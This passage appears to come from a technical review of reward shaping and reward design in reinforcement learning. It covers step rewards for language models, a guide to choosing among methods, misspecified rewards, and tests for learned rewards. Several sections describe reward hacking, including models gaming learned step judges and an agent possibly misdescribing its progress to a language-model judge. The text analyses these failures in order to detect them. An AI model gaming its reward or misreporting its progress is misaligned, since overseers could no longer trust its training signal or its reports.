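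A prover that makes four attempts and keeps the best is somewhat stronger than the learner. If the learner's chance of success is p, the prover's is 1 − (1 − p)⁴, so its chances after the four steps are 0.59, 0.94, 0.87 and almost 1. Most of the credit then goes to the useful idea in step 2 instead of the completion in step 4. In the paper's experiments, compared with a learned model that scored only final outcomes, progress rewards made reinforcement learning five to six times more sample-efficient and raised accuracy by more than 6%.

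Measuring these chances directly takes many attempts. To estimate a chance of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05, the prover has to finish the answer 100 times from the same point. Setlur and colleagues therefore train a network to predict progress. The rewards then take little computation to produce, but they can be wrong.

PRIME, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, needs neither repeated attempts nor labels for individual steps. It trains a second language model to tell right answers from wrong ones and compares it with a fixed reference model. The reward for a step is

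β log (probability of the step under the second model / probability under the reference model).

If β is 0.05, a step that is three times as likely under the second model as under the reference model gets a reward of 0.055, and one that is half as likely gets −0.035. The second model is trained only to make these rewards add up to a high total for right answers and a low total for wrong ones. A step can therefore get a high reward because it often appears in right answers, even if it didn't contribute to them. PRIME keeps retraining the second model on the learner's latest answers, so the learner can't exploit the same error indefinitely. Cui and colleagues report that PRIME reached the same training reward about 2.5 times faster than training with final-answer rewards.

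### The dispute over step rewards

DeepSeek-AI (2025) listed learned step rewards among its unsuccessful attempts in developing *DeepSeek-R1*. It gave three reasons. Dividing general reasoning into clear steps is difficult. Judging whether a step is correct is also difficult, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels are expensive. A learned judge leads to reward hacking, in which the model raises its reward without reasoning better, and retraining the judge takes more computation. DeepSeek instead trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with rule-based checks of the final answer and the format, and the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

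The four-step example shows how such exploitation can arise. If a network estimates the chances, the progress rewards add up to the last estimate minus the first, 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, whether or not the answer is right. A model can therefore earn 0.7 with a wrong answer that the network rates as likely to be right. Replacing the last estimate with the actual result corrects the total. A right answer then gets another 0.1, for a total of 0.8, and a wrong one loses 0.9, for −0.2. This is the same precaution as setting a potential to zero at the end of an episode. But a learner that credits each step with its own reward can still learn from the misleading 0.5 in step 4.

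These findings conflict less than they seem to. DeepSeek showed that final-answer rewards can be enough for a very large model on problems with checkable answers. It also reported a failed attempt to use step rewards, but gave no measurements and did not claim that they can never work. Setlur et al. and Cui et al. measured gains from step rewards, but on much smaller models, where successes are rarer and extra guidance should matter more.

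By October 2026, some of this research had turned to agents that act over many steps. *World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) asks an existing language model how much of a task an agent has completed and rewards changes in its answer, without training a judge. In two text-based environments, one with household tasks and one with science experiments, seven models identified which of two situations was further along with an average accuracy of 92.5%. Placing a situation on a list of milestones was harder, with an average accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 15% to 20% for guessing.

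The milestones come from the task description and one successful example, so the method still needs some information about each task. Each milestone has a value between 0 and 1, which serves as the potential. With complete returns, the potentials of the intermediate situations would cancel, as in other potential-based shaping. Zhao and colleagues prevent this by using a factor ρ between 0 and 1 to give later rewards less weight.

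In the four-step example, the detour in step 3 gets a credit of −0.1 + 0.5ρ, with no other discounting and excluding the reward for the final answer. This credit is 0.4 at ρ = 1, where the later recovery counts fully, 0.15 at ρ = 0.5, and −0.1 at ρ = 0, where only the step itself counts. A lower ρ therefore makes the mistake easier to identify, but it breaks the cancellation that makes potential-based shaping safe. The formula also keeps the potential of the final situation, so an agent that fails after reaching a late milestone still gets some credit.

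Zhao and colleagues report that this method achieved higher success rates than GRPO with only final-outcome rewards in every configuration they tested. This is evidence for step rewards in long tasks with clear milestones, but it leaves open whether they help in mathematical reasoning, where milestones are harder to define. The accuracy tests also don't measure how well the judge stays accurate when an agent trains on its verdicts. The judge's input can include the agent's own reasoning, so an agent might learn to describe progress it has not made.

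## Choosing a method by what is known about the designer and the agent

The methods differ most in what they require, so a designer can rule out most of the options by answering seven questions in order.

1. Is there a model of the task that someone can solve, even roughly? If so, its values can serve as a fixed potential. For a software learner this is usually the cheapest choice, because errors in the values cost training time but leave the optimal policies unchanged. Logs or solved related tasks can replace the model.
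2. Can the designer see what the learner currently does? With an exact solution as well, ExpAdaRD can put the reward where the learner is weak. Without one, a teacher program can still adjust the weights of several rewards according to the learner's results.
3. Can the designer differentiate the learner's update? If so, gradient methods such as LIRPG can improve the reward during training. BiPaRS and BARFI suit a designer who already has a shaping reward but doubts its quality.
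4. How many training runs can the designer afford? A search needs only scores, but many of them. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, used 1,560 runs to choose two rewards with twelve numbers each. Language models can reduce the cost. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares systems that write and revise reward code, reports a useful search with 40 runs.
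5. Does the learner ever reach the task reward unaided? If 1,000 independent trial episodes produce no success, the success rate is probably below 0.3%. Gradient methods and rankings of past episodes then have almost nothing to work with, and the learner needs an exploration bonus, as in ExploRS, or outside knowledge.
6. Must people read the reward? This favours ExpRD, a small tree or a short program.
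7. Must the task's optimal policies stay optimal? If so, the safest course is to put the available information into a fixed potential that is zero wherever an episode ends.

A search can sometimes succeed where ordinary training fails, because one of its candidate rewards may lead the learner to the task reward. In one of Metoyer's tasks, the better of two baselines averaged 0.6% success over the first million steps. Training with the reward the search selected averaged 37% success over two million steps.

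| Method | What the designer must know | Access to the learner | Compute | Guarantee | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential from a solved or simplified model | A model, which may be rough | None | One solve | Exact if the potential is fixed | Low, unless the model has few stages |
| Potential from the learner's own values | Nothing | Its value estimates | Very little | Proved only for weak shaping with a table | Low |
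| ExpRD | The task's solution | None | Hundreds of small solves | No wrong policy becomes optimal, apart from ties | High |
| ExpAdaRD | The task's solution | Its policy and the states it visits | One solve per redesign | Holds for each reward, not for the sequence | Medium, with blocks or a tree |
| Population search | A fitness measure and a set of rewards | Scores only | Hundreds of runs or more | None, unless the candidates are potentials | Depends on the candidates |
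| LIRPG, BiPaRS, BARFI | The task reward, and a shaping reward for the last two | Its parameters and update rule | Extra gradients; BARFI also trains the learner repeatedly | None | Low |
| SORS, SASR | What counts as a better or successful episode | Stored episodes | A little more than one run | SORS needs correct rankings and no randomness; SASR has none | Low |
| ExploRS | Nothing | Action probabilities and stored episodes | A little more than one run | None for the full method | Low |
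| Reward code from a language model | A task description and a fitness measure | Scores and training statistics | Tens to hundreds of runs | None | High, but names can mislead |
| Potential from a vision-language model | A task description and images | Stored steps | Many model queries | Exact for each potential, not for the sequence | Low |

Bahrpeyma classified 21 forms of adaptive shaping and found none that both chooses its reward by measured return and preserves the optimal policies exactly. A designer can still combine the two, for example by evolving the weights of a fixed potential, as Elfwing and colleagues did.

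For an ordinary single-agent task with sparse rewards, Bahrpeyma suggests starting with potentials based on the learner's own values or with corrected exploration bonuses. Only the bonuses can help a learner that never finds the reward.

### When the task reward is wrong

Every method in the table assumes that the task reward is correct. If it is wrong, successful shaping makes the learner reach the wrong behaviour sooner, and policy-invariant shaping can't correct the error because it preserves the task reward's optimal policies.

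Such mistakes are common even in small tasks. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 experienced practitioners to train an agent in a version of the hungry-thirsty grid. The goal was simply to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, yet 53% of the practitioners wrote a reward whose optimal policy did something else. They tended to judge each action by itself, whereas the learner adds up rewards over time.

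Published benchmarks have the same problem. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, 9 of 67 trained policies earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward for making a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, and raters found all nine unnatural. Scripts that made the humanoid hop facing backwards or rock in place earned about as much, so the benchmark's reward was at fault. In another task, a robot scratching a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The only raters were two of the paper's authors, but the script results and the force reading don't depend on their opinion.

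A wrong reward can also seem harmless until the agent becomes more capable. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes capability thresholds at which an agent's behaviour changes and its true reward drops sharply. If shaping speeds up learning, the agent may cross such a threshold within a training budget that was safe without shaping.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose treating a written reward as evidence of what its author wanted. Singh and colleagues had assumed that the learner was limited and the fitness measure correct. Here the person writing the reward is limited, and the robot has to infer the intended reward. The model assumes that

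P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × intended return),

where the intended return is what the robot would earn, by the author's true standards, if it followed the written reward in the environment the author had in mind. The number β measures how good the author is at writing rewards. If β is 2, a reward that would earn one point more is e², or about 7.4, times as likely. The robot combines this with prior beliefs to work out which intended rewards are plausible.

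Suppose an engineer gives a warehouse robot a reward of 100 for a delivery and −1 per metre, and tests it in a building with dry floors. The real building has a wet patch, which the written reward doesn't account for. The engineer's true extra penalty for each metre of wet floor might be 0, 5 or 20. All three would produce the same behaviour and return in the dry building, so the test can't show which is right. The total penalty for crossing three metres of wet floor would be 3 under the written reward but 63 in the worst case. The penalty for a dry detour of 13 metres is 13 in every case. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour, while one that follows the written reward literally crosses the patch.

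Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested reward inference in a grid with dirt, grass and targets, adding lava only after the reward was fixed. Robots that inferred the intended reward entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. This also held when the robots saw only 50 raw numbers per cell and had no indicator for lava. All methods did worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

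The method must solve planning problems during inference, and it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes this assumption and requires only a prior over rewards and a workable way to update it. Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that would be useful, such as a new charging mat. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect asking the designer further questions to be important.

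A designer who uses both techniques should be careful about which reward the robot interprets. A fixed potential causes no trouble, but if a search has added a bonus to help a weak learner, the robot might wrongly infer that the designer wants what the bonus rewards.

### When the learner or its surroundings change

In the corridor, a bonus of 2 for entering B helped a learner that looked two rewards ahead but trapped one that looked three ahead. Booth and colleagues found the same dependence on the learner when they compared 5,196 rewards for the hungry-thirsty grid, changing the discount factor, the learning rate or the whole algorithm. Some rewards that worked well in one setting worked badly in another, and the rankings of rewards were largely uncorrelated across settings. Among the 30 practitioners, 68% had written a reward overfitted to their own algorithm or settings.

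A reward learned with one kind of agent can transfer to another. The lifetime reward that Zheng and colleagues learned with policy-gradient agents also worked for Q-learning agents. Training it on many new agents and varied tasks probably helped.

A reward model trained alongside one agent may suit only that agent. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) examined rewards learned from human preferences between behaviours of an agent trained at the same time. It concludes that such rewards may be unreliable for training a new agent from scratch. One likely reason is that a new agent makes beginner's mistakes that are missing from the reward model's recent training data, or from all of it.

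A learned reward can also produce the right behaviour even when it differs from the intended reward. In a grid world studied in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), the intended reward was positive when the agent reached the goal and the goal block disappeared from view. The learned reward was instead negative whenever a goal block was visible. Both rewards favour the same behaviour when there is one block, but they could favour different behaviour if there were a second block that never disappeared.

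Metoyer tested a reward found by search, first in a new task and then in a familiar task with a new shortcut. The agent received this reward for seeing new views, picking up or dropping objects, and opening or closing doors and boxes. In the new task, this reward outperformed the task reward alone, a novelty bonus and a reward found by random search, but only 4 of 20 agents solved the task. With an earlier hand-designed reward that used task-specific events, 20 of 20 solved it.

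In the familiar task, Metoyer then added an action that reset the internal "needs" on which the reward depended, so the agent could get reward immediately by taking it. Average success during training fell from 83% to 14%. The search had never included this action, so it had not selected for a reward that resisted it. The experiment covers one learning algorithm in small grid worlds, but a designer can apply the lesson with little effort by listing the actions and objects that will exist only after deployment.

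### When the designer's model is wrong

ExpRD needs a more accurate task model than potential-based shaping does. A designer can also be wrong about the learner, and some of these errors matter much more than others.

*Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) studies this for a teacher who chooses examples instead of rewards. The learner in their model keeps a score for each possible rule and multiplies it by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate, whenever an example contradicts that rule. The teacher stops when the model predicts a small enough error.

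If the teacher misjudges the learner's initial scores by up to 20% in either direction, the final error is provably at most 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5 times the target. This guarantee does not cover cases where the teacher misjudges the learning rate.

For example, suppose a learner starts with equal belief in a right rule and a wrong one, and every example contradicts the wrong one. A teacher who thinks η is 0.5 expects ten examples to reduce the wrong rule's score to 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1% of its starting value. If η is really 0.1, the score only falls to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the learner picks the wrong rule 26% of the time. A teacher who thinks η is 0.1 when it is really 0.5 gives 66 examples when ten would do.

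In simulations of teaching people to tell moths from butterflies, most of the damage came from stopping the teaching at the wrong time. Devidze and colleagues therefore suggest deciding when to stop by measuring the learner's actual progress. The same advice applies to shaping rewards that fade on a timetable, because a timetable assumes a learning speed. It is safer to fade the reward when the return on the task reward shows that the learner no longer needs help.

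### A warehouse robot with a good simulator

Suppose a robot has to collect a bin from a shelf and take it to a packing station. The floor map gives a simplified model that includes only the robot's position and whether it has the bin. A computer can solve this model in moments, whereas a good simulator doesn't supply a solution.

If a delivery is worth 1, the discount is 0.99 and the robot is d steps from delivering, the potential is 0.99^d, which is 0.37 at 100 steps away. From there, a step along the shortest route gives a shaping reward of 0, and a step back gives −0.007. The penalty is small, but the robot receives it immediately, and the designer can scale it up.

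The designer can also read the robot's policy, differentiate its update and run hundreds of simulations, but none of this is necessary if the potential already makes the robot learn quickly. Gripping the bin is harder because the map contains no information about contact. If trial episodes show that the robot almost never grips a bin, a language model could propose subgoals for a second potential. The next option is to search over reward programs, which loses the guarantee.

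Limits on force and collisions belong in the task reward, not only in the shaping reward. Contact force is hard to see, so a vision model that evaluates the grip should also receive the force readings. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, human ratings of task completion from video correlated at 0.78 with benchmark scores on ordinary manipulation tasks, but only at 0.36 on tasks where a robot assists a person.

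Before deployment, the designer should list things in the warehouse that the simulator lacks, such as wet floors, children or a reset button within the robot's reach. The robot can stop and ask for help when it meets something on the list. If engineers later retrain the robot on site with another algorithm, they can keep the potential without changing the task, but they would have to retest a reward found by search.

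### A tutoring program for human learners

Suppose a program teaches pupils to code by having them guide a cartoon character to a key and then to a door. The program has the solution to each puzzle, but it awards points so that the pupils learn to find it themselves.

The answers to the other questions rule out most methods. The program can only estimate a pupil's policy from attempts, and nobody can differentiate a pupil's learning or restart it hundreds of times. Pupils have to understand the points, and some will look for ways to collect them without finishing. If picking up the key always earns five points, a pupil can drop it and pick it up again. ExpRD fits best because it limits the number of rewarded situations and prevents such loops. A potential would also prevent them, but it would take points away for reasons few pupils could follow.

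The designer has to choose how many steps ahead the points should be informative. Pupils may treat points as a judgment of their last action, much as the practitioners in Booth and colleagues' study did, so including a horizon of zero is sensible.

Sorting pupils into a few groups by the step they find hard, and designing one reward for each group, would be more practical than adapting the points to each pupil. The results that Devidze and colleagues had with varied learners are a reason to adapt to each pupil, but estimates from one pupil's attempts are rough. If 30 pupils in a group each make ten attempts at a step, and 20% of the attempts succeed, the standard error of the success rate is about 2 percentage points, compared with 8 for a single pupil with 25 attempts. The true uncertainty for the group is larger because its pupils still differ.

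The program should withdraw the points when a pupil starts solving new puzzles without them, instead of after a fixed number of lessons. The task reward also needs care, because a pupil can finish a puzzle by copying, without learning to code. Solving a later puzzle without points or hints is a better measure of learning. A school would also have to check that the points help people learn, a question Devidze left to future work.

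## Testing a learned reward before relying on it

A reward can look good at the end of the design process because of luck, because it suits one learner, or because the agent has found a way to earn it without doing the task. The six checks below test for these failures. The last two need no training, so a designer with a small model of the task can run them first.

### Plot the designed return and the task return

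At regular intervals during training, the designer should run the current policy and record its return under the designed reward and under the task reward alone. If the designed return rises while the task return stays flat or falls, the agent is probably exploiting the designed reward. Bahrpeyma recommends making this comparison throughout training.

In the corridor with a bonus of 2 for entering B, an agent that walks straight out from A has a designed return of 10.1 and a task return of 8.1. If it switches to moving between B and C forever, its designed return rises to 10.5 and its task return drops to zero. A plot of the designed return alone would show this change as a 4% improvement.

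A flat task return is normal early on, when the agent may be following useful guidance towards its first success. If the reward changes during training, the designed return can rise without any change in behaviour. The designer can test for this by scoring the same saved episodes with the old and new rewards.

A low prediction error cannot replace this check when the reward is a trained model. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a model with a low error on its data can still produce a policy that performs badly, mainly because training moves the agent away from that data. Suppose a model wrongly gives a reward of 2 for moving left from C and is otherwise exact. If that move makes up 1% of the data, the average error is only 0.02. But an agent trained on the model will move between B and C forever, so the model will be wrong about half of its moves.

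Measurements of task success can also be wrong. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used a vision-language model to score video clips in which the camera angle hid the relevant outcome, and the researchers noticed only when they watched the clips themselves. The two human raters agreed well on whether the agent had completed the task (a correlation of 0.83) but less well on whether it had done so naturally (0.54).

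### Count the search in the cost

If a search takes C full-length training runs and finds a reward that makes learning k times faster, each later use saves 1 − 1/k of a run. After C / (1 − 1/k) uses, the total savings equal the training used in the search.

| Search | Speed-up | Later uses needed to repay it |
|---|---|---|
| 200 full-length runs | 5 times | 250 |
| 200 full-length runs | 25 times | About 208 |
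| 200 runs, each a fifth of full length | 5 times | 50 |
| 40 full-length runs | 5 times | 50 |

A speed-up greater than fivefold hardly changes the result, because a fivefold speed-up already saves 80% of each run. Reducing the compute used by the search matters much more. In *A Bird's-Eye View*, the CARD system trained one candidate reward per round, while the others trained eight. CARD used about a tenth of the training steps and did worse, but by less than the researchers expected from the difference in compute.

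A learning curve that starts after the search has finished leaves out the 200 runs the search used. A designer who needs only one agent should compare the search with using the same number of runs on the unshaped learner, for example to tune its settings. The formula does not apply if the unshaped learner never succeeds. In that case, the designer can compare the total training each method needs to produce one successful agent.

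### Compare with simpler remedies

Each comparison in the table rules out a different explanation for the gain, provided every alternative gets a similar tuning budget.

| Alternative | What a tie with the learned reward suggests |
|---|---|
| The task reward alone | The task did not need shaping |
| A simple exploration bonus | The gain came from trying more things, not from better guidance |
| A tuned hand-written reward | Automation saved labour at most |
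| The task reward with a larger learning rate | The learned reward mainly made the updates larger |

The comparison with the task reward alone is easy to neglect. In the study by Booth and colleagues, 97% of the practitioners added shaping, even though every algorithm available to them could learn from the task reward. When the researchers trained two of these algorithms, PPO and A2C, on 107 valid rewards from the study, the task reward did best with both.

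A stronger learning algorithm is another alternative to try. *Bird's-Eye View* used a modest version of PPO for some benchmarks because a stronger learner solved several of the tasks with almost any reasonable reward.

For a reward that adapts during training, Bahrpeyma also recommends testing a version in which the updates stop. If the learner does just as well with the frozen reward, the adaptation is not responsible for the gain.

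Independent comparisons matter because most papers evaluate their own methods. *A Bird's-Eye View* compared six published systems, using the same learner for all six on each benchmark. REvolve, which evolves several separate groups of rewards, did best on three of the four benchmarks. None of the other five consistently beat the rest.

The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

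- giving the language model a history of four earlier turns
- summarising the feedback it receives
- ranking rewards by task success
- evaluating each policy at the point in training where its designed return was highest

With 30 choices and 95% intervals, chance alone would produce about 0.75 apparent improvements on average. The results suggest that many of the reported advantages depend on the setting. They do not show that the original claims were wrong, because the language model and learners differed from those in the original papers.

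Missing details also make replication difficult. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox et al., 2021) found that only one of ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step.

### Change the seed, the learner and the environment

The score used to select a reward usually overestimates how well that reward performs, so the designer needs to test it again in new training runs with different random seeds. Booth and colleagues' experiments on the hungry-thirsty grid include an example. Over ten runs, agents trained on one reward spent an average of 46 steps per 200-step episode not hungry with DDQN, a deep version of Q-learning, and almost none with A2C. In 30 further runs, the averages implied by the reported intervals were about 28 steps with DDQN and 3 with A2C. The difference between the algorithms remained, but it shrank by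 almost half.

#### How Booth and colleagues measured overfitting

Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it performs better than another reward in the setting where the designer chose it but worse than that other reward across a wider range of settings. They tested 5,196 rewards, each consisting of four numbers, one for each state the agent could be in (hungry or not, and thirsty or not). They chose each number from nine values and left out obviously wrong combinations. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward in each setting and ranked the rewards by the agents' task performance.

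Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a rank correlation of only 0.07, so two randomly chosen rewards kept the same order about 54% of the time, barely more often than by chance. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. For pairs of algorithms tested on the study's 107 rewards, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Noise in the ten-run averages probably lowered these figures, but some reversals were clear. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 runs, agents trained on it spent about 6 steps per episode not hungry with a discount factor of 0.99, and 47 with a discount factor of 0.8.

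The 30 practitioners included 17 doctoral students and 7 advanced undergraduates, all from four US research universities. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average. The researchers then retrained agents on all these rewards with standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a practitioner's final reward as overfitted if a reward that person had rejected did clearly better with at least one of the three algorithms.

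The 68% who had overfitted by this measure were 15 of 22 practitioners. The 22 exclude eight others who had either tried only one reward or submitted one that was invalid even in the easiest layouts. The measure includes fairly mild cases, since a difference of four steps per episode was enough, but the worst cases were severe. With DDQN, the agent was not hungry for about 28 steps per episode under a reward that one practitioner rejected, compared with 0.2 under the reward that practitioner chose. All this evidence comes from one small grid world.

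#### Does automated search have the same problem?

An automated search that scores every candidate reward with one learner can overfit in the same way. It may overfit more than a person does, because it picks the best of hundreds of rewards instead of about four. Booth and colleagues note that automated methods usually find a reward first and then keep it fixed while tuning the rest of the system. They suggest that tuning everything together may be better.

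Averaging each score over many learners reduces the risk of overfitting, but scoring 200 candidates in nine settings would take 1,800 runs. Searching in one setting and then retraining agents from scratch on the best five rewards in eight other settings, with five seeds each, takes far fewer. This adds 200 runs to the search and doubles the number of times the reward must be used, from 250 to 500, before it saves as much training as the search took. If a different reward performs best in each setting, the one that scored best in the search was probably overfitted.

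Retraining from scratch matters most for rewards learned alongside an agent. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) tested two such rewards in a maze where a point must go around a wall to reach a goal. The agents trained alongside the rewards had task returns of −5.4 and −5.1, close to the −5.2 from training on the true reward. New agents trained on the finished rewards reached only −27.3 and −30.7.

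#### Stronger agents and unfamiliar environments

The designer should also test the reward with a more capable learner than the one that will first use it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on nine faulty rewards in four environments and scored them on the true reward. The rewards were faulty in three ways. If a traffic controller is meant to keep commute times and acceleration low, for example, a faulty reward might give the two goals the wrong weights, use average speed in place of commute time, or measure only part of the road.

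With some of these faults, the agent crossed a capability threshold as its network grew. Good results with a small network, or a smooth trend across several sizes, therefore do not show that a larger network will be safe. A useful test is to increase network size and training time separately and plot task return against each.

Altered environments can reveal faults that never matter in the original environment. He and Dragan, in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), searched for environments that would help a designer correct a driving reward. This worked better than choosing environments at random or picking the ones that looked hardest. In one useful case, the autonomous car crashed on a nearly empty road with two human-driven vehicles. A set of tests should therefore include ordinary-looking situations as well as difficult ones. The experiment used simulated designers, so it does not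 show how well people would use the method.

### Solve small models exactly

If the task has a small model, the designer can check policy invariance directly, without training a learner:

1. Solve the model for the designed reward, using the learner's actual discount factor.
2. In each state, list every action that is tied for best.
3. Among the policies that use only these actions, find the one with the lowest task return.
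4. Compare this return with the best possible task return from the same starting state. If it is lower, the designed reward allows a wrong policy.

Step 3 is needed because a solver normally returns only one optimal policy, which may be good even if another is bad. The test result also depends on the discount factor. In the corridor, a bonus of 1 for entering B passes at 0.9 but fails at 0.99, where the limit on the bonus is about 0.2.

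Booth and colleagues used a simpler version of this test. For each practitioner's reward, they solved for one policy and compared its task performance with that of a policy solved for the task reward. They repeated this for all 12 placements of food and water. In the easiest layouts, where food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards were valid, but only 14 were valid in every layout. Testing only the easiest layouts would therefore have missed 11 invalid rewards. One of the invalid rewards gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under it was to keep drinking forever.

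For an adaptive reward, the designer can test copies saved at different times. These tests can reveal a bad reward, but they can't prove that the whole sequence is safe.

In tasks that are too large to solve, recorded episodes can still reveal errors. With a fixed potential that is zero at the end, the discounted shaping rewards in a complete episode should add up to −Φ(s₀). A different total points to a mistake in the code, such as a nonzero terminal potential or old and new potentials mixed in the replay buffer. For other kinds of shaping, the designer can look for loops that return to the same state with a positive total shaping reward. Such a loop may be harmless, because the task reward may still make leaving it the better choice.

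### Compare rewards without training

Gleave and colleagues proposed a way to compare two reward functions directly, called the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first removes any potential-based shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, A and S′ are a state, an action and a next state drawn at random. If a potential raises the reward for arriving in s′, it lowers the average reward for leaving s′ by a matching amount, so the two effects cancel. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ) / 2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change the distance.

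The table compares several designed rewards with the corridor's task reward, giving equal weight to the six possible moves.

| Change to the task reward | EPIC distance | Does the best policy leave the corridor? |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping with V as the potential | 0 | Yes |
| Bonus of 1.8 for entering B | 0.11 | Yes |
| Bonus of 2 for entering B | 0.12 | No |
| Penalty of 10 for moving left in A | 0.43 | Yes |

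The distance can therefore be small despite a serious fault, or large after a harmless change. Gleave and colleagues prove that it gives an upper bound on how much task return an agent can lose by following the other reward's optimal policy, but this bound can be very loose. For the bonus of 2, the bound is more than 400, although an agent starting in A can lose at most 8.1.

The distance was more informative in the maze experiment. Two learned rewards with distances of 0.04 and 0.07 trained agents almost as well as the true reward, and they also worked when the researchers moved the wall. The two rewards that failed with new agents had distances of 0.57 and 0.78.

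These results depend on which moves are in the sample. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that was correct everywhere except near one distant spot, where it gave a higher reward than the goal did. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on moves from a random policy and almost zero on moves from an expert, yet agents trained on it failed. A mixture of random and expert moves raised the distance to 0.40 because it included the faulty area more often.

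*A Bird's-Eye View* found almost no relationship between EPIC distance and benchmark score, with correlations of −0.08 and 0.08 on two sets of tasks. One possible reason is that its sample of moves came from a competent policy, much like the expert sample that missed the fault in Mirage. Another is that EPIC is designed to ignore potential-based shaping. The distance between the task reward and the same reward shaped with V is 0, although the shaped reward is much easier to learn from. EPIC can therefore help detect a reward that describes the wrong task, but it cannot predict learning speed.

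*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on moves outside their training data, where their values may be inaccurate. In the corridor, for example, EPIC's averages include a jump from A straight to the exit. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of comparing rewards from only a few sampled moves.

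EPIC also needs a trusted reward for comparison. If there isn't one, a person can rank several behaviours, and the designer can check whether the learned reward ranks them in the same order. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric based on this idea.

Suppose a person prefers walking straight out of the corridor to turning back once, and turning back once to never leaving. With a bonus of 1.8, the designed returns from A are 9.90, 9.82 and 9.47, which match this ranking. With a bonus of 2, they are 10.10, 10.18 and 10.53, which reverse it. This comparison exposes a fault that barely changed the EPIC distance, but only if the designer thinks to include the bad behaviour among the behaviours compared. It can also mislead if the person's stated ranking differs from what they really want.
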